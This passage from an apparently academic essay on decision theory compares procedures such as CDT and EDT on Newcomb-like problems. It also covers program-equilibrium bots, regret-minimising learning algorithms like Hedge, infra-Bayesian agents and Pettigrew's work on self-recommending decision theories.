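This dependence is easier to understand for a designer choosing between procedures. If the organiser has built the boxes for X and will not change them, and X takes only the transparent box, the designer should install Y and collect $2,000. If the organiser will examine whichever procedure the agent finally has, installing Y also changes the contents, and no procedure can earn more than $1,000. The same distinction determined which Newcomb problems a selector should send to EDT.

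Causal decision theorists have long held that a rational agent can choose rightly and still end up poorer. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem usually leave with more money, and their supporters ask, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Causalists usually reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky describes their view by comparing the problem to a superintelligence that pays people to believe the sky is green, where the payment may make the belief profitable without making it reasonable.

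Allan Gibbard and William Harper, whom Yudkowsky quotes, challenged the question about riches by imagining a million people who open the opaque box first and then decide whether to take a visible $1,000 as well. Ten thousand of them find $1,000,000, and only 100 of those also take the $1,000. The other 9,900 explain that if they were the sort of person who would take it, they wouldn't be millionaires. Gibbard and Harper thought it absurd to leave the $1,000 at that point, and concluded that an argument recommending it must be faulty. Yudkowsky replies that any agent able to bind itself before the forecast would choose to leave the $1,000. A causalist can accept this and still call it a mistake to leave the money once the box is open.

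Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can reward a bad theory. Their example is "alphabetical decision theory", which always picks the act whose name comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could make its followers rich by paying only them. We can dismiss that success because we already know that the theory gives terrible advice elsewhere. But dismissing a new theory's success in the same way assumes that its advice is bad, which is the point in dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that Newcomb's problem is different, because its predictor pays anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons.

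Greene agrees that the predictor does not reward people *for* irrationality. He argues that if causalists think the rational act is the one with the best effects, they should accept that rational agents sometimes end up worse off. This seems the more honest form of their position, and it requires no complaint about the predictor.

Parfit's hitchhiker makes such a complaint harder to defend. In Yudkowsky's version, rescuing the hitchhiker costs the driver $20 in food and petrol, and the driver wants $100 in return. A selfish driver has an ordinary financial reason to leave behind anyone who won't pay, and doesn't care whether the hitchhiker is rational. Payoffs can therefore depend on an agent's dispositions even when nobody set out to test a decision theory.

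In Newcomb's problem, causalists can also argue, as the philosopher James Joyce does, that one-boxers do better because they have better options, since their opaque box is usually full. Causalists cannot use this defence for Skalse's boxes for CDT, because the contents are the same for everyone. A CDT agent that earns less than its rivals has turned down an option that it also had.

### Programs that read each other's code

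A similar obstacle appears when programs play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that act on what they can prove about their opponents. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When FairBot plays itself, each copy seems to be waiting for the other, but by Löb's theorem both find the proof and cooperate. The theorem says that if a suitable formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S.

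FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, and so misses a chance to gain by defecting. PrudentBot corrects this by cooperating only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against CooperateBot, and never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

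TrollBot cooperates with a program only if it can prove that the program would cooperate with DefectBot. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

| Opponent | CooperateBot gets | PrudentBot gets |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 0 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 |
| TrollBot | 2 | 1 |

PrudentBot dominates CooperateBot against the first three opponents but loses to it against TrollBot, which punishes PrudentBot for defending itself against DefectBot.

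For any program, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. Barasz and colleagues report a similar result even when all the programs are "modal agents", which act only on what they can prove about how their opponents behave. If two modal agents ever act differently against some modal agent, another modal agent will cooperate with the first and defect against the second. An optimal program therefore cannot be defined as one that does best against every opponent, and Barasz and colleagues leave open whether a weaker definition would be both natural and useful.

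By Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, TrollBot is a less fair test than the two boxes because it responds to what a program would do in a different game. The mind reader who pays people disposed to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem does the same. Other opponents react to a program's code rather than its behavior. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes CliqueBot, which cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own, so it defects even against a program that behaves the same way but is written differently. Barasz and colleagues don't expect to meet a naturally occurring TrollBot, and think PrudentBot may be good enough against the modal agents one might encounter, though they have no formal argument for this.

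Some opponents cause problems for many agents without targeting a particular one. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of FairBot variants that require increasingly elaborate proofs before they cooperate. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with the variants that require sufficiently elaborate proofs, because its ability to predict its opponents is limited.

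The limits of what a procedure can prove also help explain why X loses with the two boxes. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* concerns a version of updateless decision theory that chooses by proving what would follow from each act. A problem is provably fair if it can be proved that agents who act alike get the same result. On any such problem, this theory does at least as well as a given rival if its axioms are strong enough to prove what the rival chooses and what it gets. Stronger axioms would therefore let the theory win in a problem built for its weaker version. But the theory with those axioms is a new procedure, as S+ was, and someone can build a new problem for it. For every provably fair problem, some version of the theory does as well as possible, but no single version does so on all of them.

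## Learning from results which procedure to use

No procedure is best on every problem, but an agent that faces many problems can try to do nearly as well in total as the best single procedure in its portfolio, without knowing beforehand which one that is. The agent's regret is the amount by which its total falls short of that procedure's. If regret grows more slowly than the number of problems, the agent's average result approaches that of the best procedure. Researchers in online learning, the study of repeated decisions, have found simple methods that achieve this whatever problems come up.

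### The Hedge algorithm

Suppose that in each round every procedure in the portfolio would bring a loss between 0 and 1, and that the agent learns all these losses after choosing. The obvious method, using whichever procedure has lost least so far, can fail badly. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) gives an example in which one procedure's losses are ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and another's are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. From the second round on, the procedure with the smaller total loss is always the one about to lose 1. An agent that uses this method loses almost T over T rounds, while either procedure alone would have lost only about T/2.

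Hedge, a multiplicative-weights algorithm, shifts between procedures gradually. As *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) sets it out, the agent starts by giving each procedure a weight of 1. In each round it picks a procedure at random, with a probability equal to that procedure's share of the total weight. Afterwards it updates every weight:

new weight = old weight × e^(−η × loss)

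The learning rate η (eta) determines how strongly the agent reacts to each result. If there are N procedures and the agent sets η to √(8 ln N / T), its expected regret after T rounds is at most

√(T ln N / 2)

a result that *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits to the computer scientists Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire.

With four procedures and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.033, so a loss of 1 reduces a procedure's weight by about 3%. The regret is at most about 83 in total, or 0.0083 a round. With 1,000 procedures it would be at most about 186, because the bound depends on the logarithm of N.

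The proof follows the total weight. Let L be the total loss of the best procedure and H the agent's expected total loss. The total weight starts at N and can't end below the best procedure's own weight, which is e^(−ηL). In a round where the agent's expected loss is h, the total weight shrinks at least to e^(−ηh + η²/8) of what it was. Putting these facts together and taking logarithms gives

H − L ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

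The first term is the extra loss from starting without knowing which procedure is best, and the second is the extra loss from overreacting to individual results. A higher learning rate reduces the first and increases the second, and the recommended η makes them equal. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses a simpler argument that gives a bound twice as large.

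*On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that this guarantee holds for every sequence of bounded losses, whatever their source, and that no algorithm can improve on the rate √(T ln N) in the worst case.

The agent has to choose at random, because someone who could work out its choice in advance, like the organiser of Skalse's two boxes, could make any predictable rule fail in every round. Hedge's guarantee holds even if this person knows the agent's probabilities, but not if they also know the result of the random draw.

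Hedge also requires the agent to see how the procedures it didn't use would have done. Often an agent sees only its own result, and a variant called EXP3 is designed for that situation. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives EXP3's bound as √(7TN ln N). In the example with four procedures, this is about 623, or 0.062 a round, more than seven times the bound for Hedge.

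### Learning a procedure for each type

Hedge is guaranteed to do almost as well as the best single procedure over time, but a selector is supposed to do better by matching procedures to types. The economists Fudenberg and Levine (1995), in *Conditional Universal Consistency*, show how weak the simpler guarantee can be. A player guesses whether a coin will show heads or tails, and the outcomes alternate strictly. Always guessing heads or always guessing tails is right half the time, so a player who is right half the time has no regret, even though guessing the opposite of the previous outcome would win every round after the first.

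Their remedy is to sort the rounds into categories and learn separately in each. The player may use only information available before the outcome, such as the previous outcome or whether the round is odd or even. Within a category, the player gives each act a probability proportional to

e^(κ × average payoff)

where the average is what the act would have earned against the outcomes seen so far in that category, and κ (kappa) controls how strongly the player favours the better acts. This is close to Hedge, and an agent can treat its procedures as the acts. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the player's average payoff comes arbitrarily close to what the best fixed act for each category would have earned.

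The guarantee requires the number of categories in use to grow more slowly than the number of rounds. If every round had its own category, meeting the guarantee would mean guessing each outcome correctly, which no method can do against all opponents.

One can work out the price of extra categories by running a separate copy of Hedge in each. With m categories that come up equally often, each copy has T/m rounds to learn from, and the total regret is at most

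√(m T ln N / 2)

Twenty-five categories therefore multiply the bound by five. With four procedures and 10,000 rounds, it rises from 83 to about 416, or from 0.0083 to 0.042 a round. The categories improve the guarantee only if matching procedures to them lowers the loss by more than about 0.033 a round compared with the best single procedure. With 10,000 categories, the bound is 0.83 a round, which is almost no guarantee when losses cannot exceed 1.

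These are long-run results, and an agent might do badly while it learns. Fudenberg and Levine prove that for any rule the agent would like to follow, there is a category-based method that does at most slightly worse than that rule over any horizon and still has the long-run guarantee. For example, suppose the rule is to expect the previous outcome to repeat. The agent can use the previous outcome as its category and start with a strong expectation of repetition, as if it had already seen many repeats. If outcomes do repeat, it follows the rule. If they alternate, the evidence eventually outweighs the initial expectation and the agent starts guessing correctly.

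The best categories also depend on how other people classify. Fudenberg and Levine discuss a game in which two learners fall into an endless cycle of moves. If both start classifying rounds by the previous round, the cycle continues within each category. In their simulations, the cycle disappeared when each player classified rounds only by the other's previous move, because they then used different categories.

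### Whether a good record justifies trust

Hedge relies on past results, and David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no argument from experience can justify doing so, since any such argument already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Gerhard Schurz, a philosopher of science, thinks regret bounds offer a way around this problem. He defends meta-induction, which combines the available prediction methods according to their past success. Its regret is small whatever happens, so the case for it doesn't assume that nature is regular. Schurz (2016) acknowledges in *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction* that this seems to conflict with the theorem that all methods do equally well on average over all possible worlds.

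A small example shows that the two results are compatible. Someone predicts three outcomes, each 0 or 1, using two forecasters, one who always forecasts 0 and one who always forecasts 1. The predictor can follow the forecaster with the better record or the one with the worse record, tossing a coin when they are tied. The table gives the expected number of correct predictions for the four sequences that start with 1. By symmetry, the values are the same for the four that start with 0.

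| Outcomes | Better forecaster | Follow the better record | Follow the worse record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Following the forecaster with the better record and following the one with the worse record both average 1.5, the same as guessing at random. But following the better record never falls more than 1 short of the better forecaster, while following the worse record can fall 2.5 short.

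Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, accepts differences of this kind but denies that they solve Hume's problem. They concern how two methods compare in the same world, but the usual forms of Bayesian decision theory judge a method by its expected result, so these differences give no reason to prefer either method. He also shows that for some probability distributions over worlds, choosing the method with the worse record does better than random guessing, while choosing the one with the better record does worse. In the table, this happens if the outcomes are sure to begin 1, 0. Wolpert adds that scientists compare only a few theories at a time and change them rarely, so guarantees for constant updating among many methods offer little support for what scientists do.

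In *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023), Schurz objects, much as Sterkenburg and Grünwald did, that giving every sequence the same weight is itself an assumption about the world. He argues that averaging evenly over all probability distributions makes the same assumption, because it also gives every sequence the same weight. In the long run, this weighting gives a probability of zero to all the worlds in which meta-induction clearly beats inferior methods, although there are infinitely many of them and they are the only ones where intelligent prediction could succeed. Schurz concedes that meta-induction's small short-run regret is a real disadvantage.

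He responds to the case where the method with the worse record wins by arguing that meta-induction competes only with methods it has access to. If a perverse method keeps succeeding and the agent can see its predictions, the agent can add it to the portfolio, and its weight will grow.

For an agent with a portfolio of procedures, Schurz has the stronger argument about limiting losses. On Wolpert's own average, a method with low regret does no worse than any other, so an agent that also wants to avoid falling far behind its best procedure has a reason to choose one. But the regret bound is no reason to think that the procedure with the best record will do best in the next round. If success doesn't last, the procedures end up with similar totals and the agent's regret is low. Low regret also doesn't guarantee a good result, since every procedure in the portfolio may be bad.

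### When the environment reacts

Regret compares the agent's result with what another choice would have produced in the same rounds. This makes sense if the other choice would not have changed the rounds, but in a reactive environment, later rounds depend on what the agent did earlier.

In a prisoner's dilemma repeated 10,000 times, each player earns 3 in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. The opponent cooperates until the agent defects once, then defects in every later round. An agent that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the others. Its regret is zero, because against those same moves by the opponent, cooperating would have earned 3 in the first round and nothing after that.

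Arora and colleagues propose *policy regret*, a measure that accounts for the opponent's reactions. It compares what the agent earned with what it would have earned by always using the best fixed act, with the opponent responding to that act throughout.

| Agent | Total earned | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 10,004 | 0 | 19,996 |
| Always cooperates | 30,000 | 20,000 | 0 |

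Ordinary regret ranks the two agents in the wrong order. The cooperator has a regret of 20,000 because regret is calculated as if it could have defected in every round, earning 5 each time, while the opponent kept cooperating. Arora and colleagues describe this comparison as one in which the opponent reacts to the agent's original moves while the agent secretly plays different ones. An algorithm can even lower its regret by provoking the opponent into making every option equally bad. The later paper *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also finds that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an opponent who adapts.

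Fudenberg and Levine point out that constant defection meets their standard however the rounds are classified, since defecting gives a higher payoff in every round whatever the opponent does. They think the standard suits encounters with a series of anonymous strangers better than a long relationship with one person.

No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent who looks only at the agent's first act. They pick some act that the agent's algorithm chooses first with probability p. If the agent chooses it first, the opponent imposes a loss of 1 in every later round, and otherwise the agent loses nothing. The agent's expected loss is about pT, while using any other act throughout would have led to no loss. Ordinary regret is zero here, because after the first round all acts do equally well.

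A guarantee is possible if the opponent's reaction depends only on the agent's last few acts. To get it, the agent repeats one act for a batch of rounds and learns only from the batch's average payoff. Suppose the agent uses batches of ten and the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the agent's previous move. A batch of cooperation averages 3 after another batch of cooperation and 2.7 after a batch of defection. A batch of defection averages 1.4 after cooperation and 1 after defection. Cooperation now looks better, although defection yields more in any single round.

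If an agent that sees only its own results groups the rounds into suitable batches, its policy regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(2/3), whereas ordinary regret can be kept to about √T. Halving the guaranteed shortfall per round therefore takes eight times as many rounds for policy regret, compared with four times as many for ordinary regret.

*How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, an earlier paper by de Farias and Megiddo, applies the same idea to whole strategies, called experts. Their algorithm runs in phases, and in each phase the agent follows one expert. In phase i, the agent picks an expert at random with probability 1/i, and otherwise picks the one with the highest average earnings so far. It follows an expert for one round the first time it picks that expert, two rounds the second time, and so on. Each expert is scored only by what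 the agent earned while following it, not by what the agent might have earned by following it in other rounds.

Longer phases give the opponent time to respond to the expert, so the agent learns what each expert earns once the opponent has adjusted. Against tit-for-tat, the average payoff approaches 3 for constant cooperation and 1 for constant defection, so the agent comes to cooperate.

This works only if the opponent is *flexible*. Following an expert for long enough must bring an average reward close to a fixed value for that expert, whatever happened before, and the average must approach that value quickly enough. Opponents with short memories are often flexible. The opponent who retaliates forever isn't, because cooperation earns 3 a round before the first defection and 0 after it. The algorithm keeps experimenting, so it will eventually try defection, and from then on it can earn no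 more than 1 a round.

De Farias and Megiddo give an example where even a harmless opponent makes learning impossible. In each round, the agent and the opponent both choose heads or tails, and the agent wins if their choices differ. The opponent has a secret sequence, and will play tails forever if the agent's opening moves match it. Otherwise the opponent plays at random. An expert that knows the sequence could win every round after the opening, but the agent has only one chance to pick that expert and no information to guide the choice. If the sequence has 20 moves, an agent that guesses succeeds about once in a million attempts.

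Without flexibility, de Farias and Megiddo can still guarantee that the agent's long-run average is at least as high as the average each expert achieved when the agent followed it. Against the unforgiving opponent, this means only that the agent does as well as the experts do after cooperation has broken down. Learning which procedure to use by trying them therefore requires knowing in advance that trying the wrong one will not do permanent damage.

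### Hypotheses that bid for control

What an agent learns in repeated Newcomb problems depends on how it scores a procedure it didn't use. If it holds the contents of the boxes fixed, the Hedge algorithm gradually shifts its weight from EDT to CDT. If it counts only what each procedure earned when used, EDT scores higher.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid hypothetical scores altogether. They also drop the usual assumption that a rational agent knows every mathematical truth, including truths about its own choices. Their agent considers a set of hypotheses. In each decision problem, a hypothesis recommends an option and gives an estimate of the reward, which they call its promise. The agent also makes an estimate of its own. It counts as rational if it meets two conditions:

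- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent tests it again and again by following its recommendation, and the rewards fall short of the promises by an ever larger total.

An agent can meet these conditions by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account and bids its promise, up to the amount in the account. The agent follows the highest bidder, deducts the bid from its account and adds the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which shrinks over time but never runs out, so the agent keeps testing even hypotheses that have failed, but less and less often.

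An agent might repeatedly face Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor and payoffs scaled so that the largest prize is 1. A hypothesis that recommends taking both boxes and promises 1 receives about 0.01 on average, so it loses about 0.99 each time it wins the auction and soon cannot bid. A hypothesis that recommends taking one box and promises 0.98 receives about 0.99 on average, so it can keep bidding. The agent learns to take one box without considering what the other choice would have earned in the same round.

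A hypothesis can predict a high reward on some problems and none on the rest. It bids only where its predicted reward is high, so the auction can match procedures to problems without a separate classifier. But the agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the agent tests every hypothesis computable within some time limit, the agent itself cannot stay within that limit.

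The theory also covers problems designed to defeat the agent, such as a smaller version of Skalse's two boxes in which the certain option gives a reward of ½ and the other gives 1 or 0. A predictable agent has a regret of ½ per round whichever option it takes, so regret can't be used to choose between them. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that their agent learns to take the certain ½ almost every time, because a hypothesis that predicts ½ for that option is always correct.

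Two such agents that play each other can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each tries to maximise only its reward in the current round. Algorithms that minimise ordinary regret always end up defecting in this game. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agents can also settle near any other pattern of play that gives each agent more than it could guarantee itself. Which pattern they reach depends on their design.

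An opponent who retaliates permanently is still a problem. A hypothesis that recommends defection and predicts a payoff of 5 would keep exceeding the estimate of 3 for cooperation, so the agent would have to test it, and a single test ends cooperation permanently. The guarantees also all concern the limit of infinitely many rounds, so they don't bound how long the agent takes to learn anything.

### Preparing for the worst type

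In the experiments so far, the agent can safely test its options. If a test might be disastrous, the agent could choose the option whose worst plausible result is best. This is the idea behind infra-Bayesianism, the theory of incomplete models that Kosoy helped to develop. An infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities where it has grounds for them. Otherwise, it keeps a set of possible worlds and judges each policy by its expected result in the world where that policy does worst.

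Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working infra-Bayesian agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They first confirmed in four test environments that, with only one possible world model, it behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

They then gave the agent a choice between two options whose chances of paying out could change every round. The first option's chance could range from 30% to 70%, and the second's from 40% to 80%. The agent always chose the second, which guarantees at least a 40% chance. It would do so even if the first option kept paying more, since an adversary might be setting a trap. A Bayesian agent with an even prior would make the same choice, so the agent's advantage in this test is over agents with badly chosen priors.

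The agent also made the best choice in a Newcomb problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. It took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and both when it was below. The programmers had given it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the fact that the prediction depends on its policy, so the result shows that the agent can use such a description but not that it could work one out for itself.

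Agents do learn in the last experiment, which is also the closest to a selector's problem. Each agent must find out which of two options pays 1 with probability 0.7 and which pays 1 with probability 0.3. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the better-paying option occasionally loses 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents start with a fixed one. Regret here is the shortfall from the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

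| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The Bayesian agent with an accurate prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one in mostly risky worlds, but with a badly mistaken prior it usually suffered a catastrophe. Switching it to Thompson sampling, which explores by acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from the agent's beliefs, reduced its median regret only to 595.2.

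When most worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent, which suggests that the cautious agent chose the option with the lower reward almost every time. Whether such caution is worthwhile depends on how likely the prior is to be wrong, and Aryal and colleagues tested only an accurate prior and an extremely inaccurate one. Their agent handles only small problems in which its actions don't change the state of the world, and its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

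### Problems that come only once

An agent that faces a problem only once has no record to learn from. Hedge starts with equal weights, so with four procedures it makes its first choice uniformly at random, and its bound for a single round allows a regret of 0.83 out of a possible 1. An agent has the same problem when it meets a new category, because what it learned in other categories doesn't apply there. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent can make any choice in a given round and still satisfy their conditions.

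In some of the problems that divide decision theorists, the agent gets only one try. A hitchhiker in the desert who fails to convince the driver cannot try another procedure. The hitchhiker could use results from earlier cases by treating the ride as another case of a familiar type, such as promises made to people who are good at spotting lies. But they would have to decide which earlier cases are similar enough to count, and they would learn whether they had chosen well only after the driver had left or taken them along.

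## Which procedure a decision theory would tell you to adopt

An agent with no record to learn from still has to choose a procedure. It can treat this choice as a decision problem and solve it with a decision theory. The options are the procedures, and each is as valuable as the outcomes its choices would lead to.

### How a theory can recommend itself

Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, turns this idea into a test. An agent must choose a decision theory without knowing which decision problem it will face. Each state specifies which problem comes up, how the world is, and how the agent will break a tie if its theory permits several acts. The value of a theory in a state is the value of the act it leads the agent to pick there. A theory is self-recommending if it permits the agent to choose it, and self-undermining if it does not.

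Pettigrew argues that no self-undermining theory can be correct. If one were, everything it implied about permissible choices would be true, including that nobody may use it. But it can hardly be irrational to follow the correct theory, at least for an agent that can do so without using up resources or making errors.

Passing the test proves much less. A theory that permits every act passes because it also permits adopting itself. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, passes almost as easily. Whichever theory you adopt, you might face a problem in which every option has the lowest possible value, so no theory has a better worst case than maximin.

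Standard expected utility theory is much stricter than that, and it passes too. Pettigrew proves this for any beliefs about the world and any probabilities for the problems that might come up. Let μ(D) be the probability of facing problem D. For a finite list of problems, the expected value of using theory T is

Σ μ(D) · E[value of the act T picks in D]

Which problem comes up is independent of how the world is, so the agent uses the same beliefs about the world in every term of the sum. Expected utility theory picks an act with the highest expected value in each problem, so no other theory has a larger term for any problem, and none can have a larger total.

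In one of Pettigrew's examples, a patient is 40% confident of having one illness and 60% confident of having another. Medicine 1 is worth 9 against the first illness and 3 against the second, while medicine 2 is worth 0 and 10. The medicines' expected values are 5.4 and 6, so expected utility theory recommends medicine 2. Maximin recommends medicine 1, which the patient expects to be worse by 0.6. Maximin can't make up that loss on other problems because, by the patient's estimates, it never does better than expected utility theory.

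The same reasoning applies to a selector. An agent that can maximise expected utility without effort or error expects to gain nothing by switching procedures, and expects to do worse if the selector might ever pick an act with lower expected utility. A selector can therefore be justified only by the difficulty of the calculations or by problems that violate the theorem's assumptions.

One of those assumptions is unnecessary. In *Choosing How to Choose* (2025), the published successor to the 2023 paper, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek prove that the result still holds when the problem an agent faces is evidence about the world, as long as the agent updates its beliefs on learning which problem it faces. For example, being offered a bet on a horse may suggest that the horse is lame.

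### Theories that recommend something else

Pettigrew first raised the objection, in *Self-recommending decision theories* (2022), against a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak. Her risk-weighted expected utility theory lets a cautious agent give bad outcomes weights greater than their probabilities. The agent starts from an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by R(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If R(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If R(p) = p², a coin toss for 3 or nothing is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so the agent prefers a certain 1.

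Pettigrew calculated how an agent with R(p) = p² would rate the same theory with other exponents. The agent expects a choice between two options whose values depend on which of two states is actual, and it treats all combinations of values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. When one state has a probability of 30%, the agent rates exponents between about 1.2 and 2 above its own, so it would rather be somewhat less cautious, but it doesn't prefer ordinary expected utility theory, whose exponent is 1. Risk-seeking agents with exponents of 0.5 and 0.7 do rate ordinary expected utility theory above their own. But the preferred exponent isn't always closer to 1. An agent with R(p) = p² that expects to be offered a bet at an unknown price prefers an exponent of 2.1 under some beliefs about the price.

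The published paper shows the conflict more simply, using a pattern of preferences that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. An agent can take £1 million for certain or a share that pays £5 million unless a company goes bust, in which case it pays nothing. The company has a 1 in 11 chance of going bust. Suppose the agent has R(p) = p² and values £0, £1 million and £5 million at 0, 1 and 2. The share is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so the agent buys it.

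But suppose the agent has to leave instructions with a broker the day before. There is an 11% chance that the broker will be offered this choice, and otherwise the agent simply receives £1 million. Telling the broker to buy the share gives a 99% chance of at least £1 million and a 10% chance of £5 million, so it is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. Telling the broker to take the certain £1 million is worth 1. The agent therefore tells the broker to turn down the share, even though it would have bought the share if it had made the choice itself.

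Defenders of such theories can reply that the theories are meant for ordinary choices, not for choices between strategies. Pettigrew and colleagues answer that the theories depend only on probabilities and values, and an ordinary lottery can have the same probabilities and values as the broker's instructions. A better reply is that the example is contrived, since few people believe they have precisely an 11% chance of being offered one particular choice. Pettigrew and colleagues therefore tested a wide range of beliefs about two-option problems, with exponents from 0.5 to 2. In every case except an exponent of 1, the agent preferred a slightly different version of its theory. They have no general proof, so a defender could still hold that reasonable beliefs about future problems avoid the conflict.

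Other theories are designed for agents whose beliefs are too vague for a single probability. Philosophers represent such beliefs with a set of probability functions. One rule, Γ-maximin, picks the option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest. Pettigrew and colleagues apply it to an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A fair coin decides which of two choices the agent faces.

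| Choice | Option | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | £10 | £0 | £0 |
| First | B | £1 | £11 | £1 |
| Second | C | £11 | £1 | £11 |
| Second | D | £0 | £10 | £10 |

In the first choice, A has an expected value of £3.33 whatever the mixture, while B's could be as low as £1. In the second, D's expected value is £6.67, while C's could be as low as £4.33. Γ-maximin therefore picks A and D. But before the coin lands, the combination of A and D is worth an average of £5 whichever colour comes up, while B and C are worth an average of £6, so Γ-maximin applied at that point would pick B and C.

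In 2023 Pettigrew concluded that nearly all the rules for making decisions with vague beliefs undermine themselves. The published paper's conclusion is weaker for two of the most popular rules. One of them is E-admissibility, which permits any act that is best according to at least one probability function in the set that represents the beliefs. Some ways of following this rule are permissible by its own standard, but others are not.

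For example, suppose that an agent's set contains two probability functions, which give rain probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. A coin toss decides whether the agent is offered a bet that pays £20 if it rains or one that pays £20 if it stays dry. Either bet costs £10. E-admissibility permits accepting or refusing whichever bet is offered. But a plan to accept whichever is offered is worth £10 according to both functions, and so is a plan to refuse whichever is offered. A plan to accept only the bet on rain is worth £11 if the probability of rain is 0.6, and a plan to accept only the bet on dry weather is worth £11 if it is 0.4. Only these last two plans are E-admissible. E-admissibility also rules out a plan to toss another coin to decide whether to accept.

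A selector that chooses an act for each type of problem separately can easily break this requirement, because each act can be permissible even if the overall plan is not. To avoid this, an agent with vague beliefs has to coordinate its choices across types, much as if it had a single probability for rain.

### When the choice of procedure changes the problem

The theorem about expected utility theory assumes that the state of the world does not depend on the agent's act. Textbooks such as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* make this a condition for drawing up a table of states and acts. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are correlated with the choice, so the theorem doesn't apply. Pettigrew left open whether EDT and CDT recommend themselves. In a later lecture, *Choosing from a point of view* (2025), Pettigrew raised the worry that every theory for such problems might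 be self-undermining.

Drawing on earlier work, Oesterheld (2019) notes in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* that EDT and CDT both recommend changing to slightly different theories. If the predictor had not yet examined the procedure, a CDT agent would install one that takes one box, just as it would commit in advance to taking one box.

But the CDT agent wouldn't install EDT. If another predictor examined it yesterday, nothing it installs today can change that forecast, so it wants a procedure that takes both boxes in that case. The agent ends up with a selector that distinguishes two types of problem. It takes one box if the predictor examines the agent after the change of procedure and both boxes if the predictor did so before, even when the problems are otherwise identical.

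Pettigrew and colleagues don't count this against CDT. The CDT agent chooses a different procedure because doing so causes it to face a better problem, whereas the instructions to the broker had no effect on what anyone would offer. This is a fair defence of CDT as a theory of rational acts. But it means that CDT can be a good theory for choosing a procedure without being the procedure a designer should install.

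EDT also recommends a change of procedure in the case of the termite letter. Suppose again that 1% of houses have termites, which do $1,000,000 of damage, and that an EDT agent chooses its procedure before any letter arrives, so that its choice is no evidence about termites. If it adopts a procedure that pays on reading a letter, the predictor writes whenever the house has no termites, so paying costs an average of $990 on top of the $10,000 expected loss from termites. If it adopts one that refuses, it expects to lose only the $10,000. The agent therefore adopts a procedure that refuses, even though an EDT agent that has read the letter would pay.

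### Imposing a theory on a whole population

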